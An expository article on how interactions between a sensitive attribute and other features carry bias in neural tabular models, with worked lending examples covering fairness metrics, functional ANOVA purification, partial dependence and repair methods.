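# How Interactions with a Sensitive Attribute Carry Bias in Neural Tabular Models

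## Background: sensitive attributes, group gaps and interactions

In tabular data, each row describes one case, such as a loan application, and each column, or feature, records one property of that case, such as income or weekly hours. Banks, hospitals and employers train models on tables of past cases and use the models to help decide who gets a loan, a treatment or an interview. Often one column holds a *sensitive attribute*, written S, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that is legally or ethically suspect as a basis for unequal treatment.

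A model can treat groups unequally by adding or subtracting points for S itself. It can also let S change how much another feature counts. For example, a part-time job might lower a woman's score by twenty points but leave a man's unchanged. Statisticians call this an interaction. A repair that targets only the points for S may leave the interaction in place.

### Scores, thresholds and the models behind them

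Most of these models produce a score, which is then turned into a decision. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, write the score as R and approve an applicant if R is above some threshold t. The threshold matters for fairness because a lower score only hurts someone if it puts them below the threshold. Suppose a bank approves everyone above 50. Applicants with scores of 60 and 55 both get loans, but with the same five-point gap between 52 and 47, only the higher-scoring applicant does.

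A *neural tabular model* is a neural network whose input is a row of named features. Tables are an awkward input for such networks because their columns have no natural order, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to belong together. *Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning Should Learn Feature Interactions, Not Just Make Predictions* (Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that each column has its own meaning and that the relations between columns differ from one dataset to the next. The network therefore has to learn from the data which features are related.

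The review of the field in *TabLoRA* (2026) distinguishes three main families, with various specialised designs beside them:

- A multilayer perceptron (MLP) passes the whole row through a few layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and bends them with a nonlinear function; Kokhlikyan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks*, use a typical small one, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units.
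- An attention model, such as the widely used FT-Transformer, turns each feature into a vector and computes a weight for every pair of features, which governs how much one feature's vector draws on the other's.
- A pretrained tabular model, such as TabPFN, learns a general method of prediction from a huge number of other tables and then applies it to a new table without further training.

TabPFN's developers pretrain it once, on millions of synthetic tables that they generate from artificial systems of cause and effect (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026, *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*). The model receives real rows only at prediction time, when the user supplies labelled rows as examples alongside the row to score. Version 2 attends first across rows and then across features (*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, 2026). Because the model's weights never change for the user's task, a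 bank with a duty not to disadvantage women has no training step in which to impose a fairness constraint (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*).

Someone auditing a tabular model today may encounter gradient-boosted trees, a pretrained model or a tuned MLP. Gradient-boosted trees, which are large collections of small decision trees, were the default choice for tables for decades. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that pretrained models have replaced them as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. Tuned MLPs still predict best on very large tables, and when the model must predict for a later period or for a group it has not seen, such as a new hospital.

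### Two ways to measure a gap between groups

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. The *equalized odds gap* compares groups on two rates. The true positive rate is the rate of favourable decisions among people who merit one, and the false positive rate is the rate among people who do not. In lending, these are the approval rates for applicants who would repay and for applicants who would default.

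Take 300 invented applicants, and suppose that the bank knows how each of them would have turned out. (Real banks see repayment only for the loans they grant, which is a serious difficulty in its own right.)

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 96 | 36 |
| Would repay, refused | 24 | 24 |
| Would default, approved | 24 | 8 |
| Would default, refused | 56 | 32 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

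The bank approves 120 of 200 men (0.60) and 44 of 100 women (0.44), a demographic parity gap of 0.16. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 96 of 120 men (0.80) and 36 of 60 women (0.60), a difference of 0.20. Among those who would default, it approves 24 of 80 men (0.30) and 8 of 40 women (0.20), a difference of 0.10.

There are different conventions for combining 0.20 and 0.10 into one number. The function in Fairlearn, a widely used software toolkit, returns the larger of the two (*Common fairness metrics*). Kenfack and colleagues also use the larger, which here is 0.20. *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation* (Chang, Han and colleagues, 2023) adds them, which gives 0.30. Kokhlikyan and colleagues report them separately. "Equalized odds gap" without further comment means the larger of the two, but figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same definition.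 With more than two groups, each difference is usually the highest rate minus the lowest.

Either gap can be zero when the other is not. If 60% of men and 50% of women would repay, a perfect predictor approves exactly those people. Its equalized odds gap is zero, but its demographic parity gap is 0.10. Conversely, Hardt and colleagues note that a bank could choose carefully among men and carelessly among women, yet have no demographic parity gap because it approves both at the same rate. Liu and colleagues found a pattern similar to the first case in a small table of heart patients. For one of two sensitive attributes, the demographic parity gaps were 0.28 for an MLP and 0.30 for TabPFN, while the equalized odds gaps were only 0.04 and 0.05.

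Higher accuracy does not by itself close either gap. Kenfack and colleagues built 120 tasks from US census survey data by combining five outcomes, three sensitive attributes and eight states. TabPFN-2.5 had a mean accuracy of 77.0%, with a mean demographic parity gap of 0.121 and a mean equalized odds gap of 0.145. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, had a lower accuracy of 72.8% but smaller gaps of 0.107 and 0.134.

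Hardt and colleagues call measures like these two gaps "oblivious" because anyone can compute them from three columns (the group, the true outcome and the decision) without examining the model. This makes them practical, but it also means they can't be used to tell a direct effect of the sensitive attribute from an interaction. A gap of 0.16 could come from a model that lowers every woman's score, or from one that lowers scores for part-time work only among women.

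### Main effects and interactions

To tell those cases apart one has to look at the score itself. Here is a model with just two features, sex (s) and working hours (x). Part-time work lowers the score for women and not for men:

| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 | 60 |
| Women | 60 | 40 |

Any such table can be split into four parts:

f(s, x) = average + effect of s + effect of x + joint effect of s and x

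If each cell has the same number of applicants, the average score is 55. Men average 60 and women 50, so the effect of s is +5 for men and −5 for women. Full-timers average 60 and part-timers 50, so the effect of x is +5 for full-time and −5 for part-time. These are *main effects*, because each depends on one feature alone, averaged over the other. Adding them to the average gives 55 − 5 − 5 = 45 for a woman who works part-time, but the model gives her 40. The difference of −5 is the joint effect, or *interaction*, which is the part of the score that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. For a man who works part-time, the main effects give 55 and the model gives 60, so his joint effect is +5.

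This way of splitting a function is called the *functional ANOVA*. It extends to any number of features, with a term for each feature, each pair, each triple and so on. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) defines an interaction as variation that main effects cannot explain. A *sensitive interaction* is one that includes S. Chang and colleagues list the pairwise ones as I(gender, job) and so on, with one for each other column. A table with fifty columns therefore has forty-nine pairwise sensitive interactions, not counting triples.

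The central problem in Lengerich and colleagues' paper is that one can move points between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction, so the size of "the effect of sex" depends on how one averages the scores. If the four scores above stay the same but 80% of both men and women work full-time, the average rises to 58 and the effect of being a woman shrinks from −5 to −2. The joint effect for a part-time woman grows from −5 to −8, but her score is still 40 (58 − 2 − 8 − 8).

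Some textbooks measure effects from a baseline cell rather than from an average, as Christoph Molnar does with house prices in the chapter *Feature Interaction*. With full-time men as the baseline, the same model has a constant of 60, an effect of zero for being a woman, an effect of zero for part-time work, and a further −20 for women who work part-time. So three people could report that being a woman lowers the model's prediction by five points, two points or nothing, without any of them making an arithmetical mistake.

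The difference of differences is the same under all three ways of counting. Part-time work changes a woman's score by −20 and a man's by 0, so the difference of differences is −20. If it were zero, the two features would not interact under any of the three.

Lengerich and colleagues recommend the functional ANOVA, weighted by the true distribution of the data. It attributes as much as possible to main effects and so keeps the interactions as small as possible. The calculation above was simple because men and women worked part-time equally often. In real tables, S and x are usually related, and simple averages then mix their effects. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points to Giles Hooker's 2007 generalization, which still gives a unique split in such cases.

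### Partial dependence and the flip difference

Few real models can be written as a table of four numbers, so auditors estimate effects by feeding altered rows to the model. To compute *partial dependence* on sex, they set every row to "woman", leave all other columns unchanged, and average the scores, then repeat this with "man". In the example, if half the applicants work part-time, the averages are 50 for "woman" and 60 for "man". The *flip difference* is how far the score moves when only S is switched in a single row. It is 0 points for a full-time worker and 20 for a part-time worker. The average flip difference is therefore 10, which equals the difference between the two partial dependence values. This holds for any model, because the average of the differences is the difference of the averages.

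Partial dependence can also lose information that the flip differences contain, because positive and negative differences can cancel when averaged. The companion chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* warns of this and of another problem that arises when S is correlated with other columns. Changing S then produces some rows that would almost never occur, such as a man with a record of maternity leave, and the model's scores for those rows may mean very little.

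### Proxies

A bank usually cannot remove information about sex from its data by deleting the column for sex, because other columns also contain information about sex. A *proxy* is a permitted feature, or a combination of them, from which one can partly infer the sensitive attribute. Hardt and colleagues use the older term "redundant encodings" and regard deletion as ineffective because of them.

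One can measure how much the other columns reveal about a sensitive attribute by training a classifier to predict it from them. Kenfack and colleagues did this on income data from Alabama and got an average AUC of 0.783 over gender, race and age, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues report figures that look higher, with 87% accuracy for sex in one standard dataset and 94% for race in another, but they give no baseline. If 90% of people belong to one group, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by always naming that group, without using the other columns.

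Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained a network on law school records to predict who would pass the bar exam. With all columns present, the true positive rate was 0.96 for white men and 0.77 for Black women. After they removed gender and race and retrained the network, the rates were 0.96 and 0.83. The gap fell by about a third, from 0.19 to 0.13, and the rest remained even though neither attribute was an input.

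Proxies can also stand in for a sensitive attribute in an interaction. A network with no column for sex can still weight part-time work differently for people whose other columns resemble those of women in the data.

### The question

If a developer has controlled the separate effect of s, the second term in the four-part formula, in one of the several senses of "controlled", the fourth term, the joint term, remains and could still disadvantage a group. In the example, it lowers the scores of women who work part-time and raises the scores of women who work full-time. Whether women as a group lose by it depends on how many work part-time and where the bank sets its threshold.

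## What it means to control a main effect

A developer who claims to have controlled for sex may have deleted the sex column, set it to the same value for every applicant, forced the separate term for sex to zero, or checked the partial dependence on sex and found it flat. These steps differ in what they leave in the model.

To compare them, take again the model that scores everyone at 60 except women who work part-time, who get 40. This time there are 100 applicants, and women work part-time much more often than men:

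| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60 applicants, score 60 | 15 applicants, score 60 |
| Women | 5 applicants, score 60 | 20 applicants, score 40 |

### Deleting the column

Suppose the developer deletes the column for sex and trains a new model to reproduce the old scores as closely as possible. The new model has no input that distinguishes part-time men from part-time women, so it gives all 35 part-timers their average, (15 × 60 + 20 × 40) / 35 = 48.6. Full-timers stay at 60. The interaction between sex and hours has become a main effect of hours. Two people with the same hours now get the same score, but part-time work lowers every part-timer's score by 11.4 points, when it used to have no effect on men's scores. The penalty is this large because 20 of the 35 part-timers are women.

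*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the same mechanism in insurance. A price that ignores the sensitive attribute still depends on how likely the customer is to belong to each group, given their other features.

A main effect of S can move into other columns in the same way. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, show this with 100 invented defendants, of whom 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. They fit a linear regression to predict who will miss a court date. With race in the regression, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7. The extra 16.6 points come from race, and the regression adds them more often for Black defendants, who are more likely to have a record.

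Deleting S changes nothing if the remaining columns reveal it well enough. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) simulated salaries that rise by one unit per weekly hour worked, plus 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30. The median difference between men's and women's predicted salaries was 29.79 both with sex in the model and after they removed it and refitted. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, the same procedure reduced the difference in predictions from 0.13 to 0.07. The models were gradient-boosted trees, but a neural network can use the same correlations.

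### Giving everybody the same value

Alternatively, the developer can keep sex in the training data and enter the same value for every applicant at prediction time. Two people who match on all other columns again get the same score, since neither the main effect of sex nor any interaction with it can vary between them. Compared with deletion, this makes the model less likely to learn to use the other columns as proxies for sex. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) contains an early proposal for removing proxy effects without discarding the contentious columns.

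In a model without interactions, the value the developer enters hardly matters, because a different value moves all scores by the same amount. With an interaction, it matters a great deal, because part-time work lowers the score by 20 points if everybody is entered as a woman and not at all if everybody is entered as a man. A compromise is to score each applicant both ways and average the results, weighted by the actual shares of men and women. The penalty for part-time work is then 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 5 points, less than half of the 11.4-point penalty after deletion. The "discrimination-free price" in the insurance paper, which goes back to Lindholm and colleagues, is an average of this kind. Its weights are usually the actual shares of the groups, but the user can choose others.

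Yang and Dobbie offer two repairs that differ in this respect. The first includes race in the regression and then neutralises it in the predictions, which gives an average risk of 0.37 for white defendants and 0.64 for Black defendants, a difference of 0.27. The second estimates the regression on white defendants only and applies it to everyone, which gives 0.20 and 0.53, a difference of 0.33. The shares of defendants with a record differ by 0.5 between the groups, so a record must add about 54 percentage points to the predicted risk under the first repair and about 66 under the second. Their invented data therefore contain an interaction, because a record predicts missed court dates more strongly among white defendants than in the pooled regression. Without the interaction, the two repairs would give different levels of risk but the same difference between the groups.

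Hiabu and colleagues also tested the averaging version. The difference in simulated salaries fell from 29.79 to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours accounts for. On the Adult dataset, the difference fell to 0.05, slightly lower than after deletion. They justify the method under the assumption that sex influences the other features and the outcome in a simple known pattern, but they concede that the true pattern is generally unknown.

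A neural network can learn a difference between men and women through columns other than the one for sex, if those columns work equally well. If it has learned part of an interaction through such proxies, overwriting the column for sex leaves that part in place.

### Forcing the separate term to zero

Some models are explicit sums of terms, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. Whether a developer can control for sex by deleting its term depends on how the model divides points between that term and the joint ones. If the developer forbids a separate term for sex but leaves the joint term for sex and hours unrestricted, training can put the same points into the joint term. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues note in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) that a joint term can absorb a main effect.

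Even changing the zero point for hours can make the separate term disappear. Suppose a model's scores for women differ from its scores for men by −20 + 0.5 × weekly hours, so the coefficient for being a woman is −20. If hours are instead recorded as hours above 40, the same difference becomes 0 + 0.5 × (hours − 40). The coefficient is now zero, although nobody's score has changed.

Lengerich and colleagues make the point in general for models that contain a product of two features. For example,

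x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side has two main effects and an interaction. Shifting both features by one removes the main effects, so the right side has only a product and a constant.

They also show that two rules can look like different kinds of interaction when they are not. Take a rule that flags an applicant who is a woman *and* works part-time, and another that flags an applicant who is a woman *or* works part-time. Write 1 for a flag and 0 for none, and give the four combinations equal weight. The first rule flags a quarter of the combinations and the second three quarters. Under both, being a woman adds 0.25 to the average and so does working part-time. This is what remains for the joint term:

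| | Man, full-time | Man, part-time | Woman, full-time | Woman, part-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| OR | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The two interactions differ only in sign. Both are versions of "exclusive or", which depends only on whether the two features agree. Although the first rule needs both conditions, it is not a pure interaction, because it also has two main effects that are just as large.

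Christoph Molnar gives a similar warning in the chapter *Functional Decomposition*. If the features x₁ and x₂ are always positive, raising x₁ raises the product x₁x₂ whatever x₂ is. It would therefore be odd to say that x₁ has no effect of its own, even though the function x₁x₂ looks like a pure interaction.

### Purification

The functional ANOVA settles the matter with a condition on the joint term. In every row of its table the weighted mean must be zero, and likewise in every column. In symbols, with w(s, x) for the weight of a cell and g(s, x) for the joint term:

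Σₓ w(s, x) g(s, x) = 0 for every s, and Σₛ w(s, x) g(s, x) = 0 for every x

If a row has a nonzero mean, S alone can explain that mean, so one can move it into the main effect of S. The same rule applies to terms with three or more features. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm, which they call purification, moves these nonzero means out until none remain.

Start with all four scores in the joint table and give each cell equal weight.

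1. The row means are 60 for men and 50 for women. Move them to the term for sex. The joint table now has 0 and 0 for men, and +10 and −10 for women.
2. The column means are +5 for full-time and −5 for part-time. Move them to the term for hours. The joint table now has −5 and +5 for men, and +5 and −5 for women.
3. Every row and column now has a mean of zero. Move the average of the term for sex, 55, into the constant, which leaves +5 for men and −5 for women.

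At each step the four scores stay the same, since whatever leaves one term enters another.

With the 100 applicants as weights, one pass is not enough. The row means are 60 for men and 44 for women, because four fifths of the women work part-time. After the algorithm has moved these out and then done the same for the column means, the rows are no longer balanced: men average −0.5 and women +1.6. The algorithm therefore returns to the rows, then to the columns, and so on. The difference between the men's and women's terms goes from 16 to 13.9, 13.3 and 13.1, and settles at 13. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remaining imbalance at least halves at every step. The joint table ends up as follows:

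| | Full-time | Part-time |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −1 | +4 |
| Women | +12 | −3 |

We can check this without going through the passes by using an exact formula that Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* for features with a finite number of categories. In a two-by-two table, each entry is a constant divided by that cell's share of the data, with alternating signs. Here the constant is 0.6, and dividing it by the shares 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.20 gives magnitudes of 1, 4, 12 and 3.

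The largest entry in the joint term, +12, belongs to full-time women, whom the model scores the same as full-time men. The entry is that large because there are only five full-time women. The average and the main effects alone would give them a score of 48, and the joint term raises it to 60. An auditor who looked only at the joint term might conclude that the model favours full-time women.

If some combination never occurs, the condition no longer determines a single answer. Without the five full-time women, a 20-point penalty for being a woman would fit the remaining scores perfectly, and so would a 20-point penalty for being a woman who works part-time. Ferrere and colleagues show that their representation is unique if every combination of categories occurs, and otherwise they prefer the version with the simplest terms. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) proves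 a similar result where the data's density is bounded away from zero throughout a box. A table with dozens of columns has many empty combinations, so in practice part of the answer depends on the auditor's conventions.

Lengerich and colleagues tried purification in a study of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend and that courts use in bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica had published COMPAS scores and reoffending records for defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers trained tree-based additive models, some with pairwise interactions, to imitate the scores and to predict actual reoffending. They then purified the models that had interactions under different assumptions about the data distribution, including that all combinations of feature values are equally common and that they occur at their observed frequencies.

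The main effects changed considerably in size and occasionally in sign, even though purification alters no prediction. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the signs, first attributing their changes to the choice of distribution and later saying that this choice affected only the strength of the effects. Either way, a statement such as "race has a small main effect in this model" means little unless the reader knows whether the analyst purified the model and with what weights.

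### Flat partial dependence, and the choice of weights

Partial dependence avoids some of this trouble because anyone can compute it from the model's scores, without knowing how the model divides them into terms. But it has a choice of weights built in, because it treats sex and hours as if they were independent. When the auditor sets all 100 rows to "woman", 65 of these artificial women work full-time, but only 5 of the 25 real women do.

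Hiabu and colleagues prove that centring all terms in this independent way makes the partial dependence on a feature equal to its main effect plus a constant. *Interaction Decomposition of prediction function* (2024) also builds its main effects from centred partial dependence. A flat partial dependence therefore means the main effect is zero under independent weighting, but it may be far from zero under the joint distribution, which weights combinations of sex and hours by how often they actually occur.

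In the example, men average 60 and women average 44, a difference of 16 points. Both ways of weighting account for all 16, but they attribute them differently:

| Part of the difference | Joint weighting | Independent weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 13 | 7 |
| Hours | 3 | 3 |
| Sex and hours jointly | 0 | 6 |

Under joint weighting, the mean of the women's row is the joint term's average contribution to the scores of the actual women, and the functional ANOVA condition sets that mean to zero. An interaction between S and another feature therefore cannot shift any group's mean score. Under independent weighting, the row's mean is zero only for hypothetical women who work full-time as often as applicants in general. The actual women mostly work part-time, so the joint term lowers their mean score.

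So the claim "this interaction causes part of the gap in average scores" can be true under one weighting and false by definition under the other. Readers can't tell from a method's name which weighting it uses. Lengerich and colleagues use the joint distribution, but *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) centres each term on each feature's separate distribution, which is independent weighting.

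The choice of weighting also determines what a repair achieves. If a developer removes the main effect of sex under independent weighting, men score 58.25, full-time women 65.25 and part-time women 45.25. The partial dependence on sex is flat, but the flip difference is 7 points in favour of full-time women and 13 points against part-time women, and women still average 9 points less than men. If the developer removes the main effect under joint weighting instead, women average only 3 points less, all of it due to hours. But the partial dependence is then 6 points higher for "woman" than for "man", so an auditor who relied on it would report a bias in favour of women.

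The guarantee from joint weighting has three limits. First, it covers only interactions that include S. An interaction between income and hours can still have a different average among men and women, because the condition does not centre it within each sex. Second, the guarantee holds only for the mix of people used to compute the weights. If ten of the 25 women worked full-time instead of five, the joint term above would raise women's mean by 3 points. Third, it applies only to mean scores, which do not determine how many people in each group clear a threshold.

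The better weighting depends on the question. Independent weighting is better for asking what the model would do if only S changed, but it relies on scores for implausible rows. Joint weighting suits explanations of how real groups get their scores, but it requires estimating how often combinations of values occur, which is hard with many columns. Molnar adds that joint weighting can mix up the effects of correlated features. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, objects that one well-known version of joint weighting requires conditions that fail even for correlated normal variables and can assign a feature negative importance.

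Ruess also recalls a court case that shows why finding no bias when each attribute is checked separately proves little. Black women sued an employer for discrimination, and the court dismissed the suit because the employer had hired women, although those women were white.

### Points, probabilities and log-odds

So far the example has used points on an arbitrary scale. Most neural classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a yes to the probability of a no, and then convert the total into a probability. Whether two features interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in log-odds or in probability.

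Imagine a model in which being a man adds exactly 1 to the log-odds of approval, whatever the applicant's hours. In log-odds there is no interaction between sex and hours. In probabilities there is:

| | Woman | Man | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Full-time | 50% | 73% | 23 points |

Converting log-odds to probabilities compresses differences near 0% and 100%, so the same step in log-odds changes the probability more near 50%. A developer could therefore correctly report having removed every sensitive interaction from the log-odds, and an auditor could still find one in the probabilities.

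Lengerich and colleagues discuss a more extreme case, in which the product x₁x₂ contains an interaction but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, does not.

Epidemiologists have long had to choose a scale for measuring interactions. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, distinguish interactions on an additive scale from those on a multiplicative one. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) observe that researchers often choose the scale for practical reasons, such as study design, rather than because they believe the causes of a disease combine that way.

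Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The part-time penalty is one example, because full-time men and women have equal scores, part-time men and women do not, and no such change can make the two gaps equal. An interaction also remains if women score higher than men in one job and lower in another. But if the model favours men at every level of hours and only the size of the advantage varies, the interaction may disappear on another scale. The choice of scale does not affect approvals, since the same people pass a threshold of 50% probability and a threshold of zero log-odds.

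## How an interaction creates a gap when the main effect is zero

We can call the feature that interacts with S its *partner*. Even if S has no main effect, an interaction can create a gap between groups because they differ on the partner, or because a threshold turns a difference in spread into a difference in approvals. It can also make individuals' predictions depend on their sex while the group averages match. If a developer deletes the column for S, another column can take its place in the interaction.

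### The groups differ on the partner feature

Suppose that a fifth of a bank's applicants are women. They work 32 hours a week on average, men work 42, and the average over all applicants is 40. The bank's model gives scores between 0 and 1, and one of the terms it adds up is

c(S − p)(X − m)

Here S is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, p is the share of women (0.2), X is weekly hours in units of ten, m is the mean of X (4.0), and c is 0.3. S − p is 0.8 for a woman and −0.2 for a man, so every ten extra hours raise a woman's score by 0.24 and lower a man's by 0.06. A real model would have other terms, but the interaction term is enough to produce a gap.

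Both partial dependence curves for this term are flat, so neither sex nor hours has a main effect here, at least under independent weighting. If an auditor sets every row to "woman", the term becomes 0.24(X − 4), which averages zero because X averages 4. The same happens with "man". If the auditor instead sets everyone's hours to some fixed value, the term averages zero because S − p does.

The actual women work 32 hours on average, so the term contributes 0.24 × (−0.8) = −0.192 to their average score. The actual men work 42 hours on average, so it contributes −0.06 × 0.2 = −0.012 to theirs. Women therefore score 0.18 lower on average.

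To get the general formula, write D for the difference between the groups' means of X, women minus men (here −1).

1. The overall mean m is the average of the two group means, weighted by group size. The women's mean therefore lies (1 − p)D from m, and the men's mean lies −pD from m.
2. Put these into the term. Women average c(1 − p) × (1 − p)D = c(1 − p)²D, and men average c(−p) × (−pD) = cp²D.
3. Subtract. The gap is cD[(1 − p)² − p²], which simplifies to cD(1 − 2p).

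With the numbers above, this is 0.3 × (−1) × 0.6 = −0.18. The formula also gives the six points that the joint term contributed to the gap between men and women in the earlier example with 100 applicants. In that example, c was −20, women's probability of working part-time was 0.6 higher than men's, and p was 0.25, so the gap was −20 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −6.

If c and D stay the same and the developer centres the term on a different mix of applicants, the gap changes as follows:

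| Share of women | Gap in mean score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −0.06 |
| 20% | −0.18 |
| 10% | −0.24 |
| 5% | −0.27 |

The gap grows as the minority shrinks because a flat curve means only that sex makes no difference *on average over all applicants*. In the example, switching an applicant from "man" to "woman" changes the score by 0.3(X − 4), which is zero at 40 hours. When most applicants are men, this neutral point is close to the typical man's hours and far from the typical woman's. With equal numbers of men and women, it is halfway between them, at 37 hours, and the term lowers both groups' averages equally, by 0.075.

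The formula applies the same way to women and men. If women made up 80% of applicants, it would give +0.18, and men would lose instead. The smaller group loses when cD is negative and gains when it is positive.

A version of the formula also holds for the curved interactions that neural networks can learn. Let H be the average flip difference among women minus the average among men, always switching from "man" to "woman". For any interaction centred in the same way, the gap is H(1 − 2p). In the example, the average flip difference is −0.24 for the women and +0.06 for the men, so H is −0.30.

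The quantity H also appears in the causal literature. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, splits the gap between two groups into three parts. Applied to the bank's scores, they are:

- the average flip difference among the men, which is +0.06
- the gap that would remain if the model scored everybody as a man, which is also +0.06
- the interaction, which is H, or −0.30

The three parts of the gap add up to −0.18. With equal numbers of men and women, they would be 0.15, 0.15 and −0.30, and add up to zero. So a gap of zero in a balanced dataset is not evidence that the interaction is absent, since the other two parts may be cancelling it out.

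The mix of applicants in the test sample also affects an auditor's results. Suppose the bank centred its model on applicants of whom 20% are women, and an auditor tests it on a sample that is half women. Average hours in the sample are 37, so the partial dependence on sex is no longer flat and is 0.09 lower for "woman" than for "man". The gap between actual women and men is still 0.18 because the scores have not changed.

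Forcing the separate term for sex to zero therefore does not remove this interaction, and an auditor who relies on partial dependence will not detect it. (Under joint weighting, the gap would count as part of the main effects.) Entering the same sex for everyone does not close the gap either, because the groups still differ on hours. Entering "woman" leaves a gap of −0.24, and entering "man" leaves one of +0.06.

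To apply the formula, you need to know which feature is the partner. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) examined neural networks trained on several tables and found that, for a given sensitive attribute, one other feature interacts with it far more often than the rest. For age, that feature was marital status in the Adult census data but a different one in the German credit data, although the two datasets share many columns. An auditor therefore can't assume that the partner in one dataset will be the partner in another.

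### A threshold turns unequal spread into unequal selection

An interaction can create a gap even when the groups don't differ on the partner feature, as they did in the first example. Suppose that test results X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for both men and women. The model's score is 1.5X for men and 0.5X for women. Both groups have a mean score of zero, and the partial dependence on sex is flat. Since sex and test results are unrelated, sex has no main effect under both joint and independent weighting.

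The bank now approves everyone who scores above 1. A man needs a test result above 1/1.5 = 0.67, which 25% of men have. A woman needs a result above 1/0.5 = 2, which 2% of women have.

| Cut-off | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 75% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 16% |
| 1 | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.003% |

The interaction pulls women's scores towards the middle. This hurts women when the bank is selective and helps them when it is lenient, so the same model can be biased in opposite directions at two branches with different cut-offs. Setting a quota for the total number of approvals does not remove this bias. If half the applicants are women and the bank approves the top 10% of all applicants, about 98% of those it approves are men.

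*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) splits the indirect unfairness of a linear model into three parts: differences between the groups' means, how those differences combine with the coefficient of S, and differences in the standard deviation of the scores. The third part covers the effect in the test example. The paper's models use the same slopes for everyone, so any difference in spread comes from the data. In the test example, the data have the same spread and the slopes differ, but either difference has the same effect when a threshold is applied to the scores.

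Measurement error can also produce unequal spread. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) studies a decision maker who estimates each candidate's quality with random error that is larger in one group than in the other. Picking the candidates with the highest estimates can leave the group with the smaller errors underrepresented, even though the decision maker ignores group membership.

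The checks that miss the first kind of interaction also miss this second kind, as do the functional ANOVA under joint weighting and a comparison of mean scores. Deleting the column for sex removes the gap here, because test results contain no information about sex. With equal numbers of men and women, a model retrained to reproduce the old scores would use a slope of 1 for everybody, and the bank would approve 16% of each group.

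### Opposite effects cancel

In the next model the groups have the same approval rates too. Each of the four cells contains a quarter of the applicants:

| | Younger | Older | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Men | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither sex nor age has a main effect, so this is the "exclusive or" pattern again. Yet changing an applicant's sex would change the score by 0.4, raising it for half of the applicants and lowering it for the other half.

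With a threshold of 0.5, the bank approves every older woman and every younger man, and nobody else. Half the women and half the men get loans, so the demographic parity gap is zero. The equalized odds gap depends on who would repay, and it is also zero if repayment is equally common in all four combinations of age and sex. In that case, neither standard measure detects that the bank treats older and younger people of the same sex differently.

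But suppose 80% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones would repay, regardless of sex. The bank then approves two thirds of the women who would repay and one third of the men who would. It also approves a quarter of the women who would default and three quarters of the men who would. The equalized odds gap is therefore 0.50, even though the demographic parity gap is still zero.

In a similar example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), age and sex are related. A start-up is 20 percentage points more likely to hire younger men and older women than younger women and older men. The direct effect of sex is zero when averaged over all applicants. However, female applicants are more often young, so being treated as men would raise their chance of being hired by about 3.5 points on average (the paper gives 3.6).

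By the same arithmetic, the male applicants would gain about 3.5 points from being treated as women, since they are more often old. Yet the start-up hires men and women at the same rate. The formula cD(1 − 2p) also gives a gap of zero, even though age and sex are related, because half the applicants are women.

Fitted models also contain interactions like this. Hiabu and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees to predict bicycle rentals and found that whether it was a working day had no main effect. But on working days the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. In a lender's model, sex could likewise have no main effect but still change predictions through its interactions with other features.

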